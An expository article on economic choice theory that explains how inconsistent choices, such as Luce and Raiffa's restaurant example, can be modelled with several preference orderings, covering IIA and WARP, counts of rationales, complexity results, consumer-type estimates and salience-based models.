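# Explaining inconsistent choices with several orderings instead of one utility function

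## What one preference ordering can and cannot explain

Choice theory is the branch of economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. Its standard explanation is that a person has a single ranking of the alternatives from best to worst and chooses the highest-ranked one available. A lot of behaviour fits this explanation, but some choices contradict every possible ranking. Since the early 2000s, economists have built models that explain such choices with several rankings. In some of these models, the ranking a person uses depends on the available options, the surroundings, or chance. In others, the person applies several criteria one after another until a single alternative remains.

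### Menus, choices and orderings

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) retells a well-known example that the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957. A customer goes to a restaurant that serves steak, chicken and frog's legs, though not every dish every night. A menu is the set of alternatives available in one choice problem. With three dishes, four menus offer more than one option: the three pairs and the full list. A choice function c picks exactly one alternative c(A) from every menu A, so it covers the customer's choice on every possible night.

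An ordering is a complete, transitive, strict ranking of the alternatives. Complete means that any two alternatives can be compared, and strict means that there are no ties. Transitive means that if steak ranks above chicken and chicken above frog's legs, then steak ranks above frog's legs. A customer with that ordering chooses steak whenever it is available, and chicken when the only other option is frog's legs.

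For a finite set of alternatives, having a preference ordering is equivalent to having a utility function. If the lowest-ranked dish is assigned a utility of 1, the next a utility of 2, and so on, the best dish on any menu is the one with the highest number.

This theory is more demanding than it may look. The customer could choose in 24 different ways across the four menus (two options on each of the three pairs, three on the full list), but there are only six orderings of three dishes, so the theory rules out 18 of the 24 patterns. With four dishes, there are 20,736 choice functions and only 24 orderings.

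One preference ordering cannot explain the choices of Luce and Raiffa's customer. He chooses chicken when the menu is steak and chicken, but steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. The ordering would have to rank chicken above steak to explain the first choice, and the reverse to explain the second.

### The test for a single ordering

This customer violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires that an alternative chosen from a menu also be chosen from every smaller menu that contains it. Removing dishes that the customer was not going to eat should not change what the customer chooses. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) states the condition formally as follows. If A is a subset of B and c(B) belongs to A, then c(A) = c(B).

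A single ordering explains every choice if and only if IIA holds. If an ordering explains every choice, IIA holds because the best item on a menu is still the best after some of the others are removed. Conversely, suppose IIA holds, and let x rank above y whenever c({x, y}) = x. This ranks every pair, but we still need to show that the ranking is transitive and explains choices from larger menus. Suppose x ranks above y and y above z. The choice from {x, y, z} can't be y, because by IIA y would then be chosen from {x, y}. It can't be z either, because z would then be chosen from {y, z}. So it is x, and by IIA x is also chosen from {x, z}, which makes the ranking transitive. Finally, by IIA, the item chosen from a larger menu is also chosen when paired with any other item on that menu, so it ranks highest. The ordering is unique because the pairwise choices determine it.

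Economists often state the test differently, as the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). If the chooser takes x from some menu that also offers y, the chooser never takes y from any menu that also offers x. For choice functions that cover all menus of a finite set, WARP and IIA are equivalent. A breach of IIA is a breach of WARP, since the chooser has taken x with y on offer and then y with x on offer. Conversely, if the chooser breaches WARP by taking x from one menu and y from another when both menus contain both items, IIA requires the choice from the pair {x, y} to be x because of the first menu and y because of the second. The choice can't be both, so the chooser also breaches IIA.

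That argument requires a observed choice from the pair {x, y}. Suppose an observer has seen only two choices, x from {x, y, z} and y from {x, y, w}. These choices violate WARP, but neither menu contains the other, so IIA does not restrict them. The equivalence holds for complete data, which are rare in practice.

Rubinstein and Salant point out that when choices violate IIA, the outcome can depend on the procedure. Luce and Raiffa's customer orders steak when he chooses from all three dishes at once. But if he is first asked whether he wants the frog's legs, declines, and is then asked to choose between steak and chicken, he orders chicken.

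### Two ways to fail

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, showed that every violation of WARP involves at least one of two basic faults. The first is a pairwise cycle, in which the chooser picks a over b, b over c, and c over a from menus of two. Longer cycles also count. The second is a violation of a condition they call Always Chosen, which requires that an item chosen over each of the others on a menu in pairwise choices also be chosen from the full menu.

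Three alternatives are few enough to check every case. Suppose the customer takes steak from the full menu. There are then eight possible patterns of choices from the three pairs.

| Steak or chicken | Steak or frog's legs | Chicken or frog's legs | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| steak | steak | chicken | one ordering: steak, chicken, frog's legs |
| steak | steak | frog's legs | one ordering: steak, frog's legs, chicken |
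| steak | frog's legs | chicken | pairwise cycle |
| chicken | steak | frog's legs | pairwise cycle |
| chicken | steak | chicken | Always Chosen fails: chicken wins both its pairs |
| chicken | frog's legs | chicken | Always Chosen fails: chicken wins both its pairs |
| steak | frog's legs | frog's legs | Always Chosen fails: frog's legs win both their pairs |
| chicken | frog's legs | frog's legs | Always Chosen fails: frog's legs win both their pairs |

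The same table, with the names swapped, describes customers who choose chicken or frog's legs from the full menu. So of the 24 choice functions, 6 come from an ordering, 6 contain a cycle, and 12 violate Always Chosen.

Luce and Raiffa's story doesn't settle how their customer's choices are inconsistent. If he uses one ordering when frog's legs are on the menu, with steak at the top, and another when they are not, with chicken above steak, we still don't know whether he would take frog's legs over chicken. If he would, his choices form a cycle, with chicken over steak, steak over frog's legs, and frog's legs over chicken. If he wouldn't, he chooses chicken over each of the other dishes in pairs but steak from the full menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, a working-paper version of their article, work through both variants. The difference matters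 because a procedure that applies criteria in a fixed sequence can produce the cycle but not the other pattern.

The general result holds for any finite number of alternatives. Manzini and Mariotti prove it by induction on that number, but there is a quicker proof. If a chooser has neither fault, the pairwise choices contain no cycle, so these choices rank the alternatives in one ordering. On any menu, the highest-ranked item is chosen over each of the others in pairs, so by Always Chosen it is also chosen from the menu. One ordering therefore explains every choice, and WARP holds. Hence a chooser who violates WARP must have at least one of the faults. Conversely, either fault alone violates WARP. If there is a cycle, whatever the chooser takes from the set of all the cycle's items is rejected in a pairwise choice against one of them. If Always Chosen fails, the chooser takes an item from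 the larger menu that is rejected in a pairwise choice against the item that beats all the others in pairs.

A chooser can have both faults, but only with four or more alternatives. When three items form a cycle, none of them wins both its pairs, so Always Chosen does not apply. If the restaurant also serves fish, a customer might choose in a cycle among steak, chicken and frog's legs, choose fish over each of them in pairs, and then order steak when all four are available.

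### Evidence that people choose in cycles

Cycles are the easier fault to look for, since questions about pairs are enough to find them. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles in people's choices in 1969. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) describes a later experiment designed to rule out several other explanations of such results. The experimenters gave 200 people booklets of twenty choices, each between two gambles. Fifteen of the choices came from five sets of three gambles, with every pair in each set appearing once. One set consisted of a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. To make accidental cycles unlikely, the experimenters mostly printed the three choices from a set on the same sheet, and they let subjects go back and revise their answers. At the end, each subject rolled a twenty-sided die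 to determine which choice would be played out for real money.

Between 14 and 29 percent of the responses to each set of three alternatives were cyclical, and 128 of the 200 subjects (64 percent) produced at least one cycle. Manzini and Mariotti cite the 64 percent as though it concerned a single set, but each subject responded to five. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would cycle on a quarter of the sets on average and have a 76 percent chance of cycling at least once in five, so the frequency of cycles alone can't distinguish odd preferences from carelessness.

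The direction of the cycles is better evidence. Loomes and colleagues were testing regret theory, which holds that people compare what they get with what the rejected gamble would have paid, and give disproportionate weight to large gaps. Under the theory, cycles can run in only one direction. In the example, a subject could choose the 60% chance of £8 over the 30% chance of £18, and the certain £4 over the 60% chance of £8, yet choose the 30% chance of £18 over the certain £4. Of the 200 subjects, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction and 19 only in the opposite one. If the two directions were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in ten trillion experiments. Loomes and colleagues concluded that random error could not explain the split.

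That conclusion is too strong, because random slips can produce one cycle more often than the other. Imagine a subject who ranks the options, from best to worst, as the certain £4, the chance of £8 and the chance of £18. One slip, on the choice between £4 and £18, produces the predicted cycle, while the opposite cycle takes two slips. This ordering was by far the most common in that set, matching the answers of 42 of the 100 subjects who saw it. So a population with consistent orderings and occasional slips would also produce more cycles in the predicted direction, though how many more depends on how often people slip. *Risky decision making* (2016), a paper on a related test of transitivity, counts the 1991 experiment among evidence that was not decisive, because transitive models could also account for the data.

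Roelofsma and Read (2000), in *Intransitive intertemporal choice*, also report cycles in choices between sums of money at different dates, in a pattern they could not reconcile with any rule that values each option separately. They think people with such cycles choose by the amount of money when the difference is large enough, and by the delay otherwise. Suppose someone ignores differences under £2, and the options are £10 in one week, £11.50 in two weeks and £13 in three. They would choose the first over the second and the second over the third because the money comes sooner, but the third over the first because it is £3 more. Manzini and Mariotti put the share of cyclical choices in Roelofsma and Read's experiment at 52 percent, with four options. However, *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice*, which also concerns choices between options at different dates, reports no systematic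 violations of transitivity.

Animals' choices can also be cyclic. Manzini and Mariotti describe a 2001 experiment by Thomas Waite on gray jays, which could fetch one raisin from 28 centimetres down a tube, two from 42 centimetres, or three from 56. At those distances, every bird preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three. A quarter of the birds were consistently intransitive.

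Always Chosen can only be violated on a menu of at least three options. These experiments all offered pairs, so none could have detected a violation. Kalai and colleagues give only anecdotal examples, such as the diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine on the list.

### What to make of such choices

A theorist can treat inconsistent choices as mistakes by assuming that the chooser has one preference ordering but sometimes fails to follow it, and adding a model of error. This is a serious option for the gambling data, as the slips in the £4 example show. It is less attractive for Luce and Raiffa's customer if he chooses the same way every time he visits.

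A second response is that the theorist has described the alternatives badly. Kalai and colleagues attribute this view to the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1993 gave the example of a guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered two slices, the guest takes the smaller; offered three, the middle one. If slices are described only by size, this breaches Always Chosen, because the guest picks the smallest slice over each of the others in pairs but not when all three are offered. But the guest may not want to look greedy. In that case "the middle slice, with a bigger one still on the plate" and "the middle slice, the biggest there" are different alternatives, and one ordering can rank them both. Sen reads the restaurant example similarly. The customer learns something about the quality of the kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu, so steak there is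 not the same prospect as steak elsewhere.

This is often right, and Kalai and colleagues agree that the theorist should add a missing motive to the description whether or not IIA fails. But it is hard to know when to stop adding detail. If steak from each menu counts as a different dish, no dish ever appears on two menus, so IIA cannot be tested and a single ordering can explain any behaviour. The tea-party story is persuasive because we already know something about cake and manners, which an observer who sees only the choices does not.

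The remaining response keeps the alternatives as they are and allows the chooser several rationales, meaning rankings or criteria that each influence some or all of the choices. It interests people who study trained agents because training might leave an agent with several learned influences on its decisions, each active only in some contexts. Proponents of shard theory call these influences shards. An agent with shards could violate IIA without making a mistake, and researchers might then be able to infer from its choices how many orderings it has and when each one applies.

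## Switching among orderings, and how many are needed

In the simplest model with several rationales, the chooser has a list of orderings and maximizes one of them on each menu. Kalai and colleagues call such a list a rationalization by multiple rationales of a choice function c if, for every menu A, the chosen item c(A) is the best item in A by at least one ordering on the list. In line with Sen's reading of the restaurant example, they suggest that the chooser groups menus by what they reveal about the items, as if each group were a different state of the world, and uses one ordering within each group.

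The definition does not restrict which ordering goes with which menu, so every choice function can be rationalized this way by giving each menu its own ordering with the chosen item at the top. But an explanation that uses a thousand orderings for a thousand menus only repeats the choices. Kalai and colleagues therefore define r(c) as the smallest number of orderings in any rationalization by multiple rationales of the choice function c. If r(c) = 1, the choices satisfy IIA, and the explanation becomes less meaningful as r(c) grows.

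### Procedures that need few orderings

Luce and Raiffa's customer needs two orderings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. Two orderings are enough for any number of dishes, as long as the presence of one particular dish determines which ordering he uses.

Another of Kalai and colleagues' examples is a person who tries to be moral, up to a point. A function u measures how moral each option is, and a function v measures how good it is for the person. The person takes the most moral option on the menu if its v-value is above some threshold v*. If it isn't, the person gives up on morality and takes the option with the highest v. Suppose that the options are jobs with these values:

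| Job | u (moral value) | v (value to the person) |
|---|---|---|
| aid work | 3 | 1 |
| teaching | 2 | 2 |
| banking | 1 | 3 |

With a threshold of 1.5, this person chooses teaching when the only offers are teaching and banking, because teaching is more moral and its v-value is acceptable. If aid work is also offered, it becomes the most moral option, but its v-value is too low, so the person switches to v and chooses banking. Adding an offer that the person rejects changes the choice from teaching to banking, so IIA fails and r(c) = 2.

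A small change to the rule makes the second ordering unnecessary. Suppose the person maximizes u if the result has a u-value above a threshold u*, and otherwise maximizes v. Although this rule uses two rankings, every choice can be explained by one ordering that puts the options with u-values above u* first, from most to least moral, and then the rest in order of v. With a threshold of 2.5 in the job example, that ordering is aid work, banking, teaching.

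Under the rule with the threshold u*, the person switches only when nothing on the menu is moral enough, because if the most moral option has a u-value below u*, so does every other option. Under the original rule, the most moral option can fail the test even when another option would have passed, as teaching would have. So a description of someone's procedure can include more than r(c) motives.

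Some procedures need more than two orderings. A recruiting officer ranks all possible candidates for an academic job, each of whom works in one field. The officer hires the best applicant from the field with the most applicants. With J fields, and at least two possible candidates in each, r(c) = J. J orderings are enough because each field can have its own ordering, which moves that field's candidates to the top and otherwise keeps the officer's ranking.

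Fewer than J orderings can't explain all of the officer's choices. Suppose there are J rounds of hiring, and the best candidate from each of the J fields applies in every round. One more candidate also applies in each round, from a different field each time. That field is then the largest, so the officer hires its best candidate. Over the J rounds, the officer hires J different people, all of whom were available every time. An ordering that explains one of these hires ranks that person above the others, so it can't explain any of the other hires.

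Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, uses the term K-violation of IIA for choices of K different items from menus that each contain all K. Explaining such choices requires at least K orderings.

### The upper limit

N orderings, each with a different item at the top, can explain any choice function on N alternatives, because whatever the chooser picks is at the top of one of them. Kalai and colleagues show that one fewer is always enough, so r(c) ≤ N − 1.

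Their proof starts from any item b that the chooser does not pick from the full set of alternatives. For each of the other N − 1 items, they use an ordering with that item first and b second. If the chooser picks some item a other than b from a menu, the ordering with a first explains the choice. If the chooser picks b, the menu can't be the full set, so at least one item x is missing from it. The ordering with x first and b second explains this choice, because b is the best item available.

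Choices among three dishes never require more than two orderings, so all 18 inconsistent choice functions in the restaurant have r(c) = 2, including those with no sensible reason behind them. A value of two is therefore not in itself evidence that Luce and Raiffa's customer has two orderings.

### Why almost all choice functions need N − 1 orderings

A small r(c) is much more informative when there are more alternatives. Kalai and colleagues proved that as the number of alternatives, N, grows, the share of choice functions that fewer than N − 1 orderings can explain goes to zero.

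The first step is to show that the orderings on a list can all have different top items. If two of them have a at the top, we can move a to the bottom of one. The other ordering still explains every choice of a. Any other choice the altered ordering explained came from a menu without a, so the move doesn't affect it. Repeating this step gives every ordering a different top item.

Suppose that N − 2 or fewer orderings explain a choice function. Then at least two items, a and b, are at the top of no ordering. Either the orderings that rank a above b or those that rank b above a make up at most half of the list. Suppose it is those that rank a above b, and let T be the set of their top items, so that T has at most (N − 2)/2 members. The chooser can never take a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T, because each ordering in this group ranks its top item, which is on the menu, above a,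 and every other ordering ranks b above a.

This rules out a lot, because many menus contain a, b and all of T. At least (N − 2)/2 other items remain, and each can be on the menu or off it, which makes at least 2^((N−2)/2) menus. In a random choice function, the chance of not taking a from any one of them is at most 1 − 1/N, and the choices from different menus are independent. There are fewer than N² × 2^N ways to select a, b and T. So the share of choice functions that N − 2 orderings can explain is at most

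N² × 2^N × (1 − 1/N)^(2^((N−2)/2)).

The last factor shrinks fast enough to outweigh the others, so the bound falls from about 1 in 600 with 20 alternatives to below 1 in 10^200 with 30.

It follows that for every N above 19, some choice function needs the full N − 1 orderings. Kalai and colleagues found it hard to construct one, but in an earlier version of their article they did so using projective geometry for N = p² + p + 1, where p is prime (for example, N = 7, 13 or 31).

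### What could refute the model

Since N − 1 orderings can explain any behaviour, no choices can refute the model as it stands. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, call it "non-testable" for this reason, and treat the number of orderings as a measure of how rational the choices are. To make the model testable, a theorist has to claim in advance that a chooser has at most K orderings, for some K well below N − 1. If the data include choices from every menu and N is large, random behaviour would almost certainly refute this claim, but with the data that experimenters usually collect, it often would not.

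Choices from pairs can't refute even K = 2. In any pair, one item is better by a given ordering and the other by its exact reverse, so those two orderings together explain every possible choice. Two orderings would therefore have been enough in the experiments with gambles and with gray jays, whatever the subjects had chosen.

In *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, Demuynck (2010) measured how much larger menus help. He simulated people choosing at random from six menus, where each of six alternatives had a fixed chance of appearing on each menu. The table gives the share of simulations in which K orderings could not explain the six choices.

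| Chance that an item is on a menu | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 77.4% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 60% | 98.6% | 32.0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 83.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 43.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with the largest menus, three orderings explained random behaviour 84 percent of the time, so a researcher who finds that three orderings fit someone's six choices has learned almost nothing about that person. A fit with two orderings is a little more informative, but only if the menus were large.

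### Choosing the second best

Kalai and colleagues also applied their method to rules defined without several orderings. Under one such rule, a person chooses the second-best item on every menu according to a fixed ranking, like a diner who orders the second-cheapest wine.

For four items ranked 1 to 4, with 1 the best, two orderings explain this rule's choices from all eleven menus of at least two items. Listed from best to worst, the orderings are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2.

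| Menu | Second best | Ordering that explains the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 1, 4 | 4 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 2, 4 | 4 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 3, 4 | 4 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |

The ordering 3, 4, 1, 2 covers the menus that contain exactly one of items 1 and 2, and the other ordering covers the rest.

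Each time the number of items doubles, one more ordering is enough. Split the items into a better half and a worse half, and suppose that n orderings already explain the rule within each half. Form n orderings of the whole set by placing an ordering of the better half on top of an ordering of the worse half. These cover every menu with two or more items from the better half, because the second-best item on the menu is then the second best of those. They also cover every menu with no items from the better half. If a menu has exactly one item from the better half, its second-best item is the best one from the worse half. A single extra ordering covers all such menus. It has the worse half first, in its true order, and then the better half. For eight items, the three orderings are

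- 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7
- 3, 4, 1, 2, 7, 8, 5, 6
- 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4

Kalai and colleagues prove that no shorter list of orderings can explain the rule, so r(c) equals log2 N, rounded up to a whole number. Suppose n orderings explain the rule, and let z be the worst item. Each other item x has a set of orderings that rank it above z. This set can't contain all n orderings, because the rule picks z from the menu {x, z}, so at least one ordering must rank z above x.

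The next step is to show that different items must have different sets of orderings that rank them above z. Some orderings must first be adjusted. Suppose x is better than y, but one of the orderings ranks y above x and both above z. If that ordering explains a choice of x from some menu, y is not on the menu. Adding y would leave x second best, because y is worse than x, so some other ordering must explain the choice of x from the larger menu. That other ordering also explains the choice from the smaller menu. The first ordering is therefore not needed to explain any choice of x, and x can be moved to the bottom of that ordering.

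Suppose x and y still had the same set after every such move. Then each ordering would rank either x above y and y above z, or z above both. No ordering would have y as the best of {x, y, z}, but the rule picks y from that set. So each of the N − 1 items other than z has a different set of orderings, and none has the full set. There are only 2^n − 1 such sets, so N is at most 2^n.

Explaining the diner's rule for a list of 1,000 wines therefore takes ten orderings. That is far below the limit of 999, but the diner needs only one ranking, by price, to follow the rule.

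### Choosing the median

The median rule needs more orderings. A voter places all possible candidates on a line from left to right and picks the middle one of those standing for election. Kalai and colleagues define the rule only for menus with an odd number of candidates, and prove that r(c), the number of orderings needed, is greater than N − 6√N and at most N − √N + 1. With 10,000 possible candidates, the rule needs more than 9,400 orderings and at most 9,901, while 9,999 are enough to explain any behaviour.

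The upper bound comes from candidates near one end of the line. For example, the candidate third from the left can be the median only of a small menu, since the menu can include at most two candidates further left. Such candidates don't need orderings of their own, because each can be placed second in several of the other candidates' orderings, so that the top candidate in at least one of those orderings is not standing.

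The lower bound is useful only when there are more than 36 candidates, but a K-violation shows the difficulty with as few as seven. With the candidates numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, the voter picks 3 from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, 4 from {3, 4, 5}, and 5 from {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. All three winners are on all three menus, so the voter's choices need at least three orderings.

Kalai and colleagues admit that for both rules the smallest set of orderings is far from any intuitive account of the chooser. They think the median voter is better described as trying to balance two opposite orderings, left to right and right to left, on every menu. Their model can't represent this because it applies a single ordering to each menu. They also concede that their account of the restaurant is appealing partly because it uses few orderings and partly because it is easy to say when the customer uses each one. They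 call for models that include rules for when each ordering applies.

### Different lists of the same length

A short list of orderings that fits the choices is rarely the only one. Liang proves that a set of three or more orderings is never the only set of its size that explains the choices, even if the observer sees every menu many times. A pair of orderings is unique only if the top item in each is last in the other.

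The reason is again that items can be moved to the bottom. If an item is at the top of one ordering, that ordering explains every choice of the item, so the item can be moved to the bottom of any other ordering and the list will still explain every choice. With two orderings, the list can therefore be unique only if each ordering's top item is already last in the other. With three, each ordering would have to rank two different items last, which is impossible. So a researcher who establishes that someone needs three orderings still can't establish which three.

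### Finding the smallest number

Computing r(c) is also hard. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007; final version 2010) proved in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* that deciding whether K orderings can explain a set of choices is NP-complete when the data may come from any collection of menus. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that quickly finds one in every case. Such an algorithm would also quickly solve every other problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists doubt that it exists.

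The proof rewrites a known hard problem as a problem about choices. This is easiest to follow with graph colouring, which is equivalent to the problem that Apesteguia and Ballester use. In graph colouring, lines connect some of the dots in a diagram, and the task is to colour the dots with as few colours as possible so that no line connects two dots of the same colour.

Each dot gets one alternative and one menu. The menu contains the dot's own alternative, those of all the dots connected to it, and a dummy item that keeps the menus distinct. The chooser always takes the dot's own alternative. If a line connects two dots, both of their alternatives are on both menus and the chooser takes a different one each time, so no single ordering explains both choices. If no lines connect the dots in a group, one ordering with the group's alternatives at the top explains all of the group's choices,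 because each of the group's menus contains only one of those alternatives. The smallest number of orderings therefore equals the smallest number of colours, so a quick way to find r(c) would be a quick way to colour any graph.

Checking whether two colours are enough is easy, so this argument does not settle whether there is a quick test for two orderings. Demuynck proved that the problem is NP-complete for K = 2 and for every larger K.

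If the observer has seen a choice from every menu, the problem is easier relative to the size of the data. Apesteguia and Ballester show that even a program that tries every possible list of orderings then runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. This helps little in practice. The result depends on the data being enormous, since 15 alternatives make 32,752 menus of two or more items. Even with only ten alternatives, the program has about 10^59 lists of nine orderings to try.

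NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, but small datasets are often manageable. Demuynck's simulations used an integer program with yes-or-no variables. Some variables record how each ordering ranks every pair of items, and others record which ordering explains each menu. The constraints make every ordering complete and transitive, assign every menu to an ordering, and require the item chosen from a menu to rank above the rest of that menu in the assigned ordering. The solver either finds a suitable set of orderings or establishes that there is none. When menus are missing from the data, the number of orderings needed to explain the observed choices is a lower bound on r(c), because another choice can raise that number but can't reduce it.

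In *Minimal Rationalizations*, Kopylov (2019) avoids much of the trouble by changing the model. He allows several choices from the same menu and requires the chosen items to be exactly those ranked first by at least one ordering. Every ordering is then used on every menu, as it would be if the chooser drew one at random. For any fixed limit on the number of orderings, his algorithm runs in polynomial time. When two orderings are enough, the pair is unique in at least 95 percent of cases. But his model no longer covers Luce and Raiffa's customer, who never orders steak when the menu is just steak and chicken.

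### Counting types of consumers

Economists have applied the same count to shopping data, where the orderings belong to different people. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, sort consumers into the smallest number of types such that a single utility function could explain all the purchases within each type. The usual approach pools all the households and treats the differences between them as an error term. According to *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (2025), this often leaves much of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

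Their main sample covers 500 Danish households and six kinds of milk. The data record how much of each kind each household bought in a month, and at what prices. If household i could have bought household j's basket for no more than it spent, but bought its own instead, its ordering must rank its own basket above j's. If j could also have afforded i's basket, j's ordering ranks the two baskets the other way, and the households can't belong to the same type. Similarly, the households in a longer cycle can't all belong to one type.

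Crawford and Pendakur did not compute the smallest number of types exactly. As Kopylov describes it, they put the households in random order and constructed upper and lower bounds. Liang gives the results, with the number of households left over for each number of types:

| Types | Households left unexplained | Households added by the last type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
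| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

A perfect sorting might leave slightly fewer households unexplained at each step, but the lower bounds show that the difference is not large.

Five orderings are few for 500 households, but the fifth accounts for only eight of them, and Liang argues that their choices may simply be mistakes. Mistakes can greatly increase the smallest number of orderings needed, because explaining the choices of someone who has one ordering and occasionally slips may require a new ordering for each slip. Mistakes can also hide an ordering. If two orderings of 100 items differ only in the last two places, they predict different choices only when the menu is those two items, so a mistake there can remove the only evidence of a second ordering.

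Liang's remedy is to penalize each ordering by choosing the number k that minimizes k + λε, where ε is the number of choices that the best k orderings leave unexplained. An ordering is worth including only if it explains more than 1/λ additional choices. Liang sets 1/λ equal to the number of observations times a rate slightly above the chooser's true error rate. With enough data, this method recovers the true number of orderings, provided that errors are rare and the orderings often lead to different choices.

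For the milk data, an assumed error rate of 1.6 percent sets the penalty at eight households, which eliminates the fifth type. A rate of 3.6 percent also eliminates the fourth, 10.6 percent leaves two types, and anything above 20 percent leaves one. The analyst has to supply the error rate, so the same 500 purchases are compatible with one to five types.

Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, makes the link with graph colouring explicit and applies it to data on labour supply in the Netherlands. Each person is a dot, and a line connects any two people whose choices together violate WARP. The smallest number of types that removes all the violations is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the graph. Cosaert then uses cluster analysis to assign people to types.

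None of these results shows that any one consumer has more than one ordering. Crawford and Pendakur observe each household only once, and a single ordering can always explain a single choice, so their five types describe differences between households. But the calculation would be the same if one household had made all 500 purchases at different times, and Liang notes that the same mathematics covers both cases.

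Researchers need several observations of each person to tell whether people have different orderings from one another or each person has several. A person with one ordering must make choices that all fit it, however many orderings exist in the population, while a person with several can make choices that conflict. Liang cites a 2012 study by Liran Einav and colleagues that has data of this sort, on financial decisions in six domains. For just over 30 percent of the subjects, a single attitude to risk could explain their decisions in all six. The other subjects may have had different orderings for different domains, but mistakes in one or two domains could have produced the same result.

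## Rules that assign an ordering to each menu

Kalai and colleagues found that their model lacks a rule for when each ordering applies. Such a rule makes an explanation appealing and also easier to refute.

Without a rule for which ordering applies to each menu, two orderings can explain all 24 choice functions for three dishes. Suppose we claim that a customer uses one ordering whenever frog's legs are on the menu and another when they aren't. The first ordering must explain his choices from three of the four menus. The claim is false if he orders chicken from the full menu but frog's legs when the only other dish is chicken. Only 10 of the 24 choice functions are compatible with the claim: the 6 that fit a single ordering, both versions of Luce and Raiffa's customer, and the same two versions with steak and chicken swapped.

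To use this test, the observer must know in advance which dish matters. The models below assume less because they restrict only the form of the rule, and the observer works out the details from the choices.

### Choice by salience

Giarlotta and Petralia (2023), in *Context-sensitive rationality*, attach an ordering to every alternative and apply the ordering of the most salient alternative on the menu. *Essays on Bounded Rationality* (Petralia 2022) describes the model more fully. An alternative can be salient without being attractive, like the frog's legs in Sen's reading of the restaurant example.

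In linear salience, all the alternatives are ranked by salience, with ties allowed, and tied alternatives have the same ordering. The chooser takes the best item on each menu according to the ordering of the menu's most salient item. In the restaurant, frog's legs are the most salient dish, and their ordering, from best to worst, is steak, chicken, frog's legs. Steak and chicken tie for salience and share the ordering chicken, steak, frog's legs.

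The salience rule also fits two earlier examples. The person who is moral up to a point can be described as treating the most moral option as the most salient. If that option is good enough for the person, its ordering ranks options by morality, and otherwise by self-interest. For the diner who orders the second-cheapest wine, the cheapest wine on the list is the most salient, and its ordering ranks the more expensive wines by increasing price and places the cheapest wine last. With 1,000 wines, this explanation uses 999 different orderings, although ten would be enough without the salience rule. But the 999 are much easier to describe because they all follow one pattern.

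### What linear salience rules out

We cannot observe the salience order directly, but we can infer parts of it from violations of IIA. Suppose that adding x to a menu moves the choice from one old item to another, which violates IIA. Then x must be more salient than everything already on the menu. If some old item were at least as salient as x, the same ordering would apply to both menus, and the choice could only stay the same or move to x.

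Two menus conflict if this reasoning leads to contradictory conclusions. Suppose a customer chooses steak from the full menu, but chooses chicken over steak and frog's legs over steak when offered only those two dishes. Adding frog's legs to the menu of steak and chicken changes the choice from chicken to steak, so frog's legs must be more salient than chicken. Adding chicken to the menu of steak and frog's legs changes the choice from frog's legs to steak, so chicken must be more salient than frog's legs, which contradicts the first conclusion.

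Petralia proves that linear salience can explain a choice function if and only if there are no conflicting menus. *Semantics meets attractiveness* (2022), an earlier working paper on the model, calls the characterizing condition WARP(S) and describes it as allowing only violations of WARP that don't conflict.

The "if" part of the proof has two steps. The first shows that if no two alternatives are each revealed to be more salient than the other, revealed salience has no cycles of three or more alternatives either, so some salience order fits all the reversals. The second considers all the menus where a given alternative x is the most salient. If one of these menus contains another, the extra alternatives are all less salient than x, so adding them can't create a reversal. IIA therefore holds among these menus, and one ordering explains the choices from all of them.

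The first step also makes the test quick to run, because it only requires checking for contradictions between two alternatives at a time. But the choices don't fully determine the explanation. Any salience order consistent with the reversals works, and the choices don't show how the ordering attached to x ranks items more salient than x, because that ordering never applies to a menu that contains them.

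There are 864 choice functions on four alternatives, counting those that differ only in the names of the alternatives as one. Of these, 40 (4.6 percent) are consistent with linear salience. In a larger set, the choices among any four alternatives must also be consistent with it, so the share falls quickly as the set grows. Petralia's upper bound on the share for 20 alternatives is 1 in 10^38.

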